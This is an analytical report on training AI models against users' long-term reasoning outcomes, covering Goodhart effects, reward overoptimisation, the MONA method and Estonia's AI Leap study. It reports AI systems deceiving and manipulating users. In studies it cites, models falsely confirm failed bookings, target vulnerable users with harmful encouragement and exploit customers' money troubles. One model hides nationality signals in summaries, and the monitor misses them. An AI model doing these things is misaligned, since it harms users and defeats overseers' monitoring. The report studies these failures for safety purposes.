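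Here V(true) is the variance of the assistants' real effects and V(error) is the variance that chance adds. Suppose the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the chance error has a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly what a trial with 1,000 users per assistant produces. The ratio is then 0.61, so a company that measures a lead of 0.10 should expect a true lead of about 0.06. This overestimate is unavoidable but fairly harmless, because a higher measured score still means a higher expected true score.

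Optimising a measure is riskier when a few of its errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often such errors occur. In some cases further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, and in others it does damage. A reasoning test could easily have such errors, since a leaked answer key can raise someone's score from 40 to 100 without improving their reasoning.

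Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed how it relates to the goal. In a company's records, users who consider more counterarguments may make better forecasts, partly because hardly anyone considers more than five. An assistant trained to increase the number of counterarguments might make people list thirty before every decision, and they might lose track of the few that matter.

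In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school examples, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills weakens the link between test scores and everything else they used to indicate, and a teacher who alters the grades breaks it. Coaching users on sunk-cost questions would similarly weaken the link between their scores on those questions and how well they reason.

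Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games a measure to serve their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A reasoning score would give several parties a similar opportunity. Users might look up the answers if the company paid them for high scores, and a product team might design features around the test if its bonuses depended on the result. A sufficiently capable assistant might also work out how the company scores it.

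### The overoptimisation curve

Seeing a measure fail is hard because it requires knowing the truth as well as the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but then the large model's score levelled off and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

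For best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of N replies, the true score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far the optimised replies have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α gives the early benefit of optimising, and β gives the rate at which the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, returns to zero when d is 10, and is negative after that. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

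Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, but this penalty did not improve the best true score available at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early. Larger reward models and more data helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart and say that their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately. Current assistants are far more capable, so the results for them could be worse than the curve suggests.

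For a reasoning score, the small reward model corresponds to whatever is used to predict users' later judgment, and the large one corresponds to their actual judgment. A company would see the predicted score rise daily but would need another long trial to learn whether users' actual judgment had started to decline.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't specific to one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the gain grows roughly as:

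√(min(log M, K))

A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop training sooner, because moving further than log M only risks overoptimisation.

This formula leaves out a constant that depends on how noisy the comparisons are, and comparisons of users' later reasoning would be extremely noisy. The ten long trials described earlier would involve 46,000 people, or 23,000 pairs. The logarithm of 23,000 is about 10 and that of a million is about 13.8, so with equally noisy labels, 23,000 pairs would support a gain only 15% lower than a million pairs would. But in the earlier example, the user with the better assistant came out ahead only 53% of the time. A label that is right 53% of the time carries about 0.0026 bits of information, compared with one bit for a label that is always right, so all 23,000 pairs would carry about 60 bits. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned very little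 from fewer than about 2,000 labels, even though those labels were free of noise.

### Ten users and a rising score

A small example illustrates the influence incentive. Suppose ten people use an assistant, and five score 40 on a reasoning test while the other five score 80, so the mean is 60. The company rewards the assistant for the mean score of those who take the next test.

Suppose four of the five low scorers stop answering. The remaining six users have a mean of (40 + 5 × 80) / 6, or about 73, though nobody reasons any better. To reach 73 without losing anyone, the assistant would have to raise all five low scorers from 40 to about 67, which would take remarkably good teaching. It could get the same reward by being slightly tiresome to users who struggle, so that they stop answering.

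The assistant could also coach all ten users in the tricks of this particular test. If each gained 13 points, the mean would again be 73.

A subtler way to raise scores is to steer users towards topics they already do well on. Suppose the company keeps the test relevant by drawing questions from the topics each user has been discussing. The low scorers average 40 because they get 20 on questions about money and 60 on questions about sport. If the assistant is curt about money and friendly about sport, these users will talk to it mostly about sport, and so will be tested mostly on sport. Their scores will rise towards 60 and the overall mean towards 70, although they are no better with money and now get less help with it.

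An assistant can raise its score by losing weak users without planning to. If some versions of its behaviour happen to drive those users away, those versions score higher and training reinforces them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulated news service whose choice of articles could change its audience. The system earned its score by predicting which articles people would click. Users who saw articles they liked came back more often, others drifted away, and everyone grew more interested in whatever the service showed them. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The simulation was built to allow such changes, so it doesn't show how common they are in real products.

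### Manipulation learned from feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on influence incentives in language models. The experiment used simulated users' approval as the reward for training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model talked with thousands of these users and then learned from the conversations they rated especially high or low.

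The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds of training it was doing serious harm. It encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or violence if they would rate it well for doing so. It told customers their trips were booked when the booking tool had failed. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme they were.

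Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users sensible. In the therapy conversations, only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions the model received implied that these users were gullible or dependent on it. The model learned to tell the two groups apart and gave harmful encouragement only to the 2%, while the rest got appropriate advice.

Neither of the remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in conventional safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it led the assistant to stop lying about the booking but start deceiving customers in another way, by suggesting that they might not want to travel after all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none for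 the model that targeted 2% of users.

These results depend on simulated people whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. The rewards also covered only one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment is therefore evidence about approval and can't show that a reward based on months of use would be worse.

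The targeting result applies most directly here, because a reasoning score is also an average. Suppose an assistant made 2% of its users worse by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 40,000 people per assistant, by the formula for planning trials, so a company could run a trial far larger than most and see nothing wrong. To find the harm, it would have to look separately at the users most at risk and know in advance who they were.

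Other work makes it more plausible that models could exploit real people, though none of it repeats the experiment over months of use. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, done at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as a company's customer assistant. In one case, a customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the company's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

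Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying money was no problem. The one model that rarely pushed the hidden goal was GPT-6.1-sol, which did so in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour is not inevitable. The models were following instructions and had not learned the tactic from a reward. But if a model can already use a user's troubles to sell, training would only have to make that behaviour more frequent.

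Monitoring would catch some exploitative replies. Jiang and colleagues' specially trained detectors identified them with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose models acting as judges averaged 62% at most. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) provides some evidence that the effects last, as changes in people's behaviour after manipulative replies were still present a week later.

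### The case for short-sighted training

One response is to give the assistant no reward for anything that happens to the user later. The assistant then gains nothing by preparing the user for a future test. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when acting on it would raise performance but the training method doesn't lead the system to do so. Ignoring later effects in training is one way to keep incentives hidden.

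*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how optimising over a longer period can lead a system to change what a user wants. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The system loses 100 points for the first one because Bob dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one because by then he approves. A system that maximises only the next reward won't show him any, but one that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him.

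Judging everything by Bob's original wishes doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system is rewarded for keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should maximise when people's preferences can change. Each either rewarded influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

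A reasoning score avoids part of this difficulty. If Bob makes forecasts, they are checked against the same events whether or not he has become a believer, so converting him would probably lower his score. The difficulty remains for decisions about values, where no event can show whether Bob was right before or after his conversion, and for any belief the test doesn't cover, since an assistant could improve Bob's forecasts while changing what he cares about.

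Another approach still optimises for long-term effects but excludes certain ways of earning the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate state" for things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. In its simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, even if it pushes them, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

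A company could apply the same idea to the ten users. It would calculate the reward as if the people who answered, and the topics they discussed, were the same as they would have been with a trusted default assistant. All ten would then count, and losing the four low scorers wouldn't raise the reward. But the company couldn't treat users' reasoning as delicate, because the proposal is to reward changes in it. It would have to separate better reasoning from other changes, such as a shift in political beliefs, though people's beliefs often shift because they have reasoned well. The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened with the default assistant. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments can't establish this without extra assumptions.

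The most developed short-sighted method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested on language models and in a simple grid world. The model learns only from the reward for its current step, so it can't learn to set up a later one. The foresight comes from an overseer, who looks at the step and predicts how useful it will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

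In one experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never mentioned nationality but learned to signal it by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this signalling. With MONA, the model did not learn to signal nationality, and it made the best decisions possible without using it.

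The researchers then replaced the overseer's predictions with the results a frozen copy of a model got by finishing the task, and the hidden signals came back. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. They cite this result as evidence of a weakness in hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind used in RLHS.

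MONA conflicts directly with the proposal to train on long-term effects. The proposal uses outcomes to correct people's impressions of what helps, whereas MONA keeps outcomes out of the reward so that the model can't exploit them. Under MONA, an experienced teacher might read each reply and estimate whether it would leave the user better at judging alone. The teacher would be unlikely to approve replies that are curt with weak users to make them leave. But the teacher could be wrong about what helps, and nothing in the training would reveal the mistake.

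MONA's developers acknowledge that it also does nothing to stop an assistant from flattering the user in a single reply, because that takes only one step. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, where they think monitoring is enough.

As a middle course, a company could run long trials, have its staff work out why one assistant did better, and then revise the guidance that overseers use. Outcomes would still affect training, but only through explanations that a person had examined. If staff found that an assistant scored better because weak users had stopped using it, they would leave that out of the guidance.

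### Influence that nobody measures

Supporters of the proposal can fairly reply that assistants trained on approval also influence users, and that nobody currently measures this influence. GPT-4o validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger even though it was trained with a short horizon. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate from rewards that covered one or two turns. Carroll and colleagues call the length of the horizon a useful but imperfect lever, because shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

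Removing the incentive to cause an effect also doesn't remove the effect. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied path-specific objectives to Krueger and colleagues' news service, users' interests drifted more slowly but still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the service picked articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be bad. That condition is doubtful when someone talks to an assistant every day about their marriage.

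The reply is a convincing argument for measuring long-term effects but a weaker one for rewarding them, since a company can measure an effect without training on it. Training on a long-term reward could discourage harms that user approval doesn't reflect, and with an excellent test it would mostly push the assistant in the right direction. With a mediocre test, the assistant would have months to coach, steer and discourage people, instead of a single conversation in which to please them. No experiment has compared the two kinds of reward on real users, so which would do more harm is unknown.

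### Safeguards

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some of the distortion is inherent in metrics. At most, a company can make it harder for an assistant to cheat on the measure than to teach users to reason better, and notice when it cheats.

Using new questions in every round prevents users and assistants from memorising answers, but assistants can still coach users on a type of question. The company therefore also needs a held-out test, which uses a different type of question and plays no part in training. If scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations on the training test but only 0.02 on the held-out test, the company would know that the gain was mostly coaching. This works only while nobody acts on the held-out result. If the company discards every model that does badly on the held-out test and tries again, it will soon be selecting models for that test too, and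 will need another.

Scoring everyone who first enrolled would include the four low scorers who left, but the company has to decide what score to give them. If it reuses their first scores, the mean goes back to 60 and the assistant gains nothing from their absence. But this could hide harm. If their reasoning had fallen from 40 to 20 before they left, the true mean would be 52, and the company would still record 60. Counting them as zero would lower the mean to 44, which would give the assistant a strong incentive to keep people answering, perhaps by making them feel they couldn't do without it. It would be better to pay a random sample of the leavers to take the test, with the invitation coming from someone other than the assistant. It would also help to keep the assistant from knowing who is in the study, so that it couldn't treat those users differently.

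The company could use the measure as a limit instead of a target, training the assistant on other things and requiring only that users' unaided reasoning not get worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this should be safer: typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which appears when someone optimises too hard. An assistant that already meets the limit gains nothing by pushing the score to an extreme. But when it falls short, training again rewards raising the score, and coaching is again the easiest way to pass.

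The company must also choose which assistant to compare each new model with. Suppose it accepts any model that lowers users' reasoning by less than 0.05 standard deviations relative to the previous model. Five updates in a year that each lowered reasoning by 0.04 would all pass, and together they would lower it by 0.20. The company could prevent this by comparing every model with the same reference assistant, provided that it kept that assistant running for a comparison group.

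Using the measure only for evaluation, and never in training, is the strongest of the four safeguards because it removes the most optimisation pressure. Training then never rewards a reply for its effect on the score, so the assistant can't learn directly how to raise it. Some pressure remains, because a company that evaluates its models will presumably also use the results to choose between them.

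### Choosing releases is slow optimisation

Choosing the best of several models is best-of-N sampling applied to whole assistants instead of replies. If a company tests four candidates, releases the one with the highest reasoning score, builds the next four from it and does this five times in a year, it has followed one of 4⁵, or 1,024, possible paths. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with best-of-N sampling as well as with reinforcement learning, so a company may overoptimise the reasoning score even if it never uses the score as a training reward.

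Luck alone can look like progress. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and the company tests each on 1,000 users. Each average will have a chance error of about 0.027 standard deviations, and the luckiest of the ten will typically score about 0.04 above the rest. After five such rounds, the company could report a gain of 0.20 standard deviations in its users' reasoning when there had been none. Testing each winner again on new users would show that the gain was not real.

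New users don't remove a real incentive to influence people, and Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can bring such an incentive back even when training rewards only immediate results. They had a simple agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earned one point more in the next. Agents trained only on the current reward defected, as intended. They then trained many agents side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although no agent's own training rewarded it for results in later rounds.

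Cooperation is harmless here, but the same kind of selection in the news service made users' interests and the make-up of the audience change faster. Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in the news service. A company that trains on approval and keeps whichever version has the best six-month reasoning score would be selecting in a similar way, with its staff doing the copying. Staff who know the measure will also tend to propose candidates that do well on it.

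Choosing between versions a few times a year puts far less pressure on the measure than millions of training updates, and it leaves time to find out why a version won. If the new version's lead disappears on a held-out test, or when the company includes users who left, it can keep the old version.

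## What stops companies from collecting the data

A company needs far less data to choose between releases by their effect on users' reasoning than to train on that effect, but it still needs months of records and repeated tests of real people. The most developed public attempt to collect such data is in education. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company built with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford.

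### OpenAI's measurement suite

The suite has five parts:

1. **System instructions** change how ChatGPT teaches, for example by telling it to check a student's understanding before moving on.
2. **Classifiers** find "learning moments" in de-identified conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction.
3. **Quality graders** score each moment on whether the learner achieved their aim and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles.
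4. **Longitudinal graders** follow the same learner's conversations over time and look for changes in persistence, engagement and study strategies.
5. **Standardised tests** from outside developers measure capabilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after a period of access.

One aim of the suite is to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes", which comes close to the proposal. But its classifiers and graders work only from transcripts, so they produce surrogate measures. The standardised tests measure what a learner can do, and OpenAI delivers them through ChatGPT. This makes them cheap to give to thousands of people, but users who have moved to a rival assistant won't see them, and those who do see them have an assistant close at hand. The suite can also use exam scores where schools provide them, which would avoid both problems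 for school subjects.

OpenAI built the suite after a trial of study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT guides students through a problem. The trial involved more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews switched off, while two other groups had access to variants of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students with access scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. No group used standard ChatGPT, so it's unclear whether the guidance helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well. OpenAI concluded that the important question was whether gains last.

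### The Estonian study

Researchers are now validating the suite in Estonia, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The study is part of AI Leap, a national programme that gives upper secondary schools a version of ChatGPT adapted for learning. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. According to *AI Leap*, Apolitical's case study for public servants, the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests.

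OpenAI (2026) committed in May to publishing the findings, and Apolitical expected them before the end of the year. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a review on a Korean developers' forum, OpenAI's November report on its education partnerships still included no measured learning outcomes. The delay isn't suspicious in itself, since students got the app only in late January. Jaan Aru, one of the Tartu researchers, said in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) that learning takes time and that nobody can optimise it down to 15 or 30 minutes.

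The foundation behind the programme also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The working group, which included a legal officer from the European Commission's AI Office, studied the app and its documents and interviewed the people in charge. It identified 12 risks, which AI Leap summarises on its website. The data risks include outsiders gaining access to what students type, and schools having too little control over the app to meet their legal duties. Another risk is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside company conveys values that conflict with the Estonian state's. The group's main conclusion was that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology.

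These are scenarios, not findings of harm. The group started work on 22 January 2026, days before students got the app, and finished on 30 June, so the first months of use went ahead without the group's advice.

### Keeping records for months

A six-month study needs records from all six months, linked to the same person. Companies have good reasons not to keep these records, including the risk of a leak.

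In Anthropic's study of its own users, Sharma and colleagues analyzed single conversations that were retained only briefly, so they couldn't check a month later whether a user's false belief had faded or spread to other subjects.

A company could reduce the conflict by storing labels instead of text. Each week, a classifier would record, for example, that a participant tried a problem before asking for help in 6 of 20 sessions, and the company would then delete the conversations. After six months it would hold 26 short rows per person and none of the private details from the conversations. But if the classifier turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct the labels. For a few thousand volunteers, it may be better to ask permission to keep the transcripts until the study ends.

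### Several assistants and changing models

Even complete records of a company's own assistant cover only part of a user's contact with AI. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and AI Leap did nothing to stop them. In ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, AI expert Aivo Vaske predicted that students would use other models if the official one didn't help directly with homework.

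Low use of the app could make its effect hard to detect in a trial. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, or about 18% of all the students. If the app raised its weekly users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations and did nothing for the others, the average across all students would rise by less than 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that would take more than 10,000 students per group. March was only the app's second full month, so use may have grown since.

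Researchers should still compare the groups as assigned, because this measures the effect of a developer offering people an assistant when they can also use others. Another difficulty in Estonia is that once every school has the app, it is hard to find a group without it.

The assistant also changes during the study. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning. Its developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it where it falls short. This is sensible for the students, but by June they may be using a quite different app from the one they got in January. If a trial found a benefit, researchers would then have trouble telling which version produced it.

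Freezing the model for six months would solve this but leave participants with an outdated product. A better solution is to hold the difference between the groups constant. Both groups would get every update to the underlying model, while one kept instructions to answer directly and the other kept instructions to ask for the user's view first. The study would then measure the effect of the instructions, which the company can keep using with later models. This would work less well for a change made through training, because the company would have to train two versions of each new model.

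OpenAI seems to have accepted that it can't wait for its product to stop changing before running studies. Its Learning Lab, a research network described in SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, is meant to continue across model releases and combine long causal studies with shorter ones that give earlier signals.

### Who answers

Estonia is also an example of how little can be learned from a small group of respondents. About 900 students tried the app before its national release, and they liked being asked questions instead of being handed answers. In a later survey, students rated their satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5. The app's net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that the percentage of students who gave it a low mark was 27.5 points higher than the percentage who would warmly recommend it.

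Only 182 students answered the satisfaction question, equal to about 2% of the accounts active in March. Students may have tired of the questions after a few months, or those with complaints may have been more eager to respond. Nobody can tell from the survey which explanation is right, and a reasoning test taken by only the same 2% would be just as hard to interpret.

A company that tested its users with a pop-up would get results mainly from people who have spare time and like tests. Schools can largely avoid this problem by testing everyone in class, but a company can't do that with adults who use its product at home. It would get a more representative sample by inviting a small random group of users and paying them well to finish.

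### Privacy law

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any use of personal data and limits that use to stated purposes. Using someone's question about her rent to estimate how well she reasons is a different purpose from answering it. The regulation makes allowances for scientific research with safeguards, but a company would struggle to show that every product test qualifies.

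Consent is the clearest legal basis for a study of adults. It must be specific, so the company would have to ask separately about taking part in the study and about training a model on the results. People must also be free to refuse and able to withdraw as easily as they agreed. When someone withdraws, removing their influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting their row from a table, which is a practical reason to use such data only for evaluation.

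The regulation gives extra protection to data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data that reveals these things indirectly. A reasoning score is not on the protected list, but a steep drop over six months might point to dementia or depression, and the conversations used to calculate the score will often touch on the listed subjects.

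OpenAI de-identifies the data in its suite, which lowers the risk but doesn't end the company's obligations. Comparing a student's answers in January with her answers in June requires linking them. If the key used to link them can also reveal her name, the data are still personal data for whoever holds the key.

Estonia had planned to start its programme in September 2025, but schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons, and the rules on minors' data didn't yet exist. The country amended its law in December. Legislation makes more sense than consent for schoolchildren, who can hardly refuse what their school has arranged, but companies that make assistants for adults can't expect a parliament to change the law for them.

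The programme also prohibits using students' conversations to train the underlying model. OpenAI could presumably still learn from the average results that one set of instructions worked better than another, and use the better set elsewhere. But turning individual students' histories into training rewards looks incompatible with the rule. The largest study of this kind can therefore guide decisions about releases and instructions, but the most ambitious form of the proposal would need other data.

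Greece, one of the first countries in OpenAI's education programme, may be stricter. According to PyTorchKR's summary of OpenAI's report, Greek rules from May 2026 require a privacy assessment before any deployment and ban profiling students and teachers. Under the GDPR, profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour. A grader that tracks one student's persistence from month to month seems to fit this definition closely. Reporting only class averages might be acceptable, depending on how the Greek authorities interpret the ban.

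### Exposure

Law and consent govern what a company may do with its records, but the company may fail. Character.AI, a service for conversations with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' chats were among the assets for sale. TechSpot reported on the objections in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the sale that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The buyer will then hold conversations that many adults had confided to a different company.

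A leak of users' reasoning scores linked to their chats would be worse than a leak of the chats alone. Anyone who had the file could rank people by how easily they could be misled and see what they worry about. Fraudsters would pay for that information, and some advertisers might too.

The best protection is for the company never to hold the combined data. A university could keep the test scores and the company the chat labels, linked by a random code that only the university can match to names. The company would receive the average result for each assistant, which is enough to choose between two assistants. Training on individual outcomes would require joining the two datasets, so the strongest use of the measure again carries the greatest risk. Contracts with participants should also cover what happens to the data if the company is sold, ideally by requiring its deletion.

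### Experimenting on how people think

People can object to what a company does even when it handles their data impeccably. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly less positively. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, but the public reaction was furious because nobody had asked the users. The researchers had relied on Facebook's general terms as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this.

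From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people such as a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For some replies, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their posting history. Members learned of the experiment only when the forum's moderators disclosed it in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

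Both cases differ from a consensual trial of two assistants, which would be a fairly simple remedy. Researchers can tell participants that the study examines how assistants affect thinking and that each person will be assigned one of two versions, without saying which one. They can explain the rest afterwards. Volunteers for such a study may be unusually reflective, however, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

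Companies attract more criticism for testing a change to their assistants on a few thousand people than for releasing it to hundreds of millions at once, with no consent form and no comparison group. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern across 16 studies. People often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone. A company that fears this reaction has a reason to keep releasing changes without measuring how they affect users' thinking.

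Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

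An assistant that openly asks for the user's own view before giving advice is very unlikely to violate this ban, but one that had learned to frighten lonely people into practising every evening might. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company could violate it even if it had wanted to improve users' reasoning. Article 5 also forbids inferring emotions in schools and workplaces from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. That rule generally doesn't cover typed chats, but it would cover a tutor that listened for frustration in a student's voice.

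### Who decides what good reasoning is

Suppose a man consults his rabbi before every major decision and does what the rabbi advises. He would score lower on a test that rewards thinking for oneself, though thirty years' experience may have taught him that the rabbi's judgment is better than his own. If a company trained its assistant on that test, the assistant would gradually talk him out of a habit he values and may be right to keep. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so one company's idea of good reasoning could change many people's habits.

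The paternalism objection is that a company has no authority to say how adults should make up their minds, and it would stand even if the measurement were flawless. OpenAI's answer in education is to let school systems decide. It expects no single thing to be right to optimise for, and wants educators to guide the trade-offs. A ministry has some authority to say what children should learn, but far less to say how adults should reason.

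Anderson and colleagues rely on permission, since users of their proposed mode would opt in, know its aims and be able to overrule it. They compare such an assistant to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says, and to a mentor who doesn't praise every idea. Both comparisons fit, because clients and protégés ask for help and can leave. They also mention a parent who refuses a child's request for candy, but critics fear that kind of relationship between assistant and user.

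Users' permission answers much of the objection that the assistant is being paternalistic. An assistant isn't bossing a woman around if she asks it to challenge her business plan and it does. Anderson and colleagues also warn that heavy-handed guidance makes people resist the assistant and use it less, so a company has its own reasons to show restraint.

The right to override an assistant protects users less than it seems to when the assistant's effect on them is gradual. Users can reject a single piece of advice that they notice and dislike, but over six months the assistant makes many small choices about which points to raise and which questions to ask, and no one of them seems worth refusing. An assistant rewarded for later test scores may also earn more reward when users override it less often, so it might learn to discourage them from doing so. The company should therefore make the override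 a product setting that the assistant can't influence, and watch whether people stop using it.

Another problem with making the mode opt-in is that the users who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to choose it. Making it compulsory would reach them, but the objection would again apply in full.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of mode. A user can learn that things she calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time without any obvious conflict with anyone's values. Scoring open-mindedness or independence requires far more contestable judgments. A company that wants to avoid imposing a view of good reasoning could test only calibration and the ability to spot demonstrably false claims, publish the tests, and leave out questions of value. Those tests would not threaten the man with the rabbi. But they would cover little of the personal advice that prompted the proposal.

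Critics who object to influencing users without their consent should hold existing assistants to the same standard, because training on approval may already influence users who never agreed to it. But that doesn't justify replacing this influence with another that users haven't agreed to.

### If the better assistant is less popular

All these barriers have workable remedies, at least for volunteers, so the main obstacle may be whether a company wants to know how its assistant affects users' reasoning. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, described the commercial difficulty by asking why anyone with a device that answers everything would choose a model that "asks you annoying questions instead". Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued interaction even when users would be better off with less.

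Suppose a company charges $20 a month and 4% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.04, or 25 months, and pays $500. If a more demanding assistant raises cancellations to 5%, the average stay falls to 20 months and revenue per subscriber falls by a fifth, to $400.

A company with a more demanding assistant might lose a smaller share of its profit than of its subscribers. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and the demanding assistant attracts 20 subscribers while a less demanding one attracts 25. If each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve, the less demanding assistant earns 25 × $12, or $300. If people send the demanding assistant fewer messages and the cost falls to $5, it earns 20 × $15, which is also $300. A company with flat subscriptions could therefore lose some subscribers without losing profit. A company that charges by the message or sells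 advertising would lose income with every question that users learned to answer for themselves.

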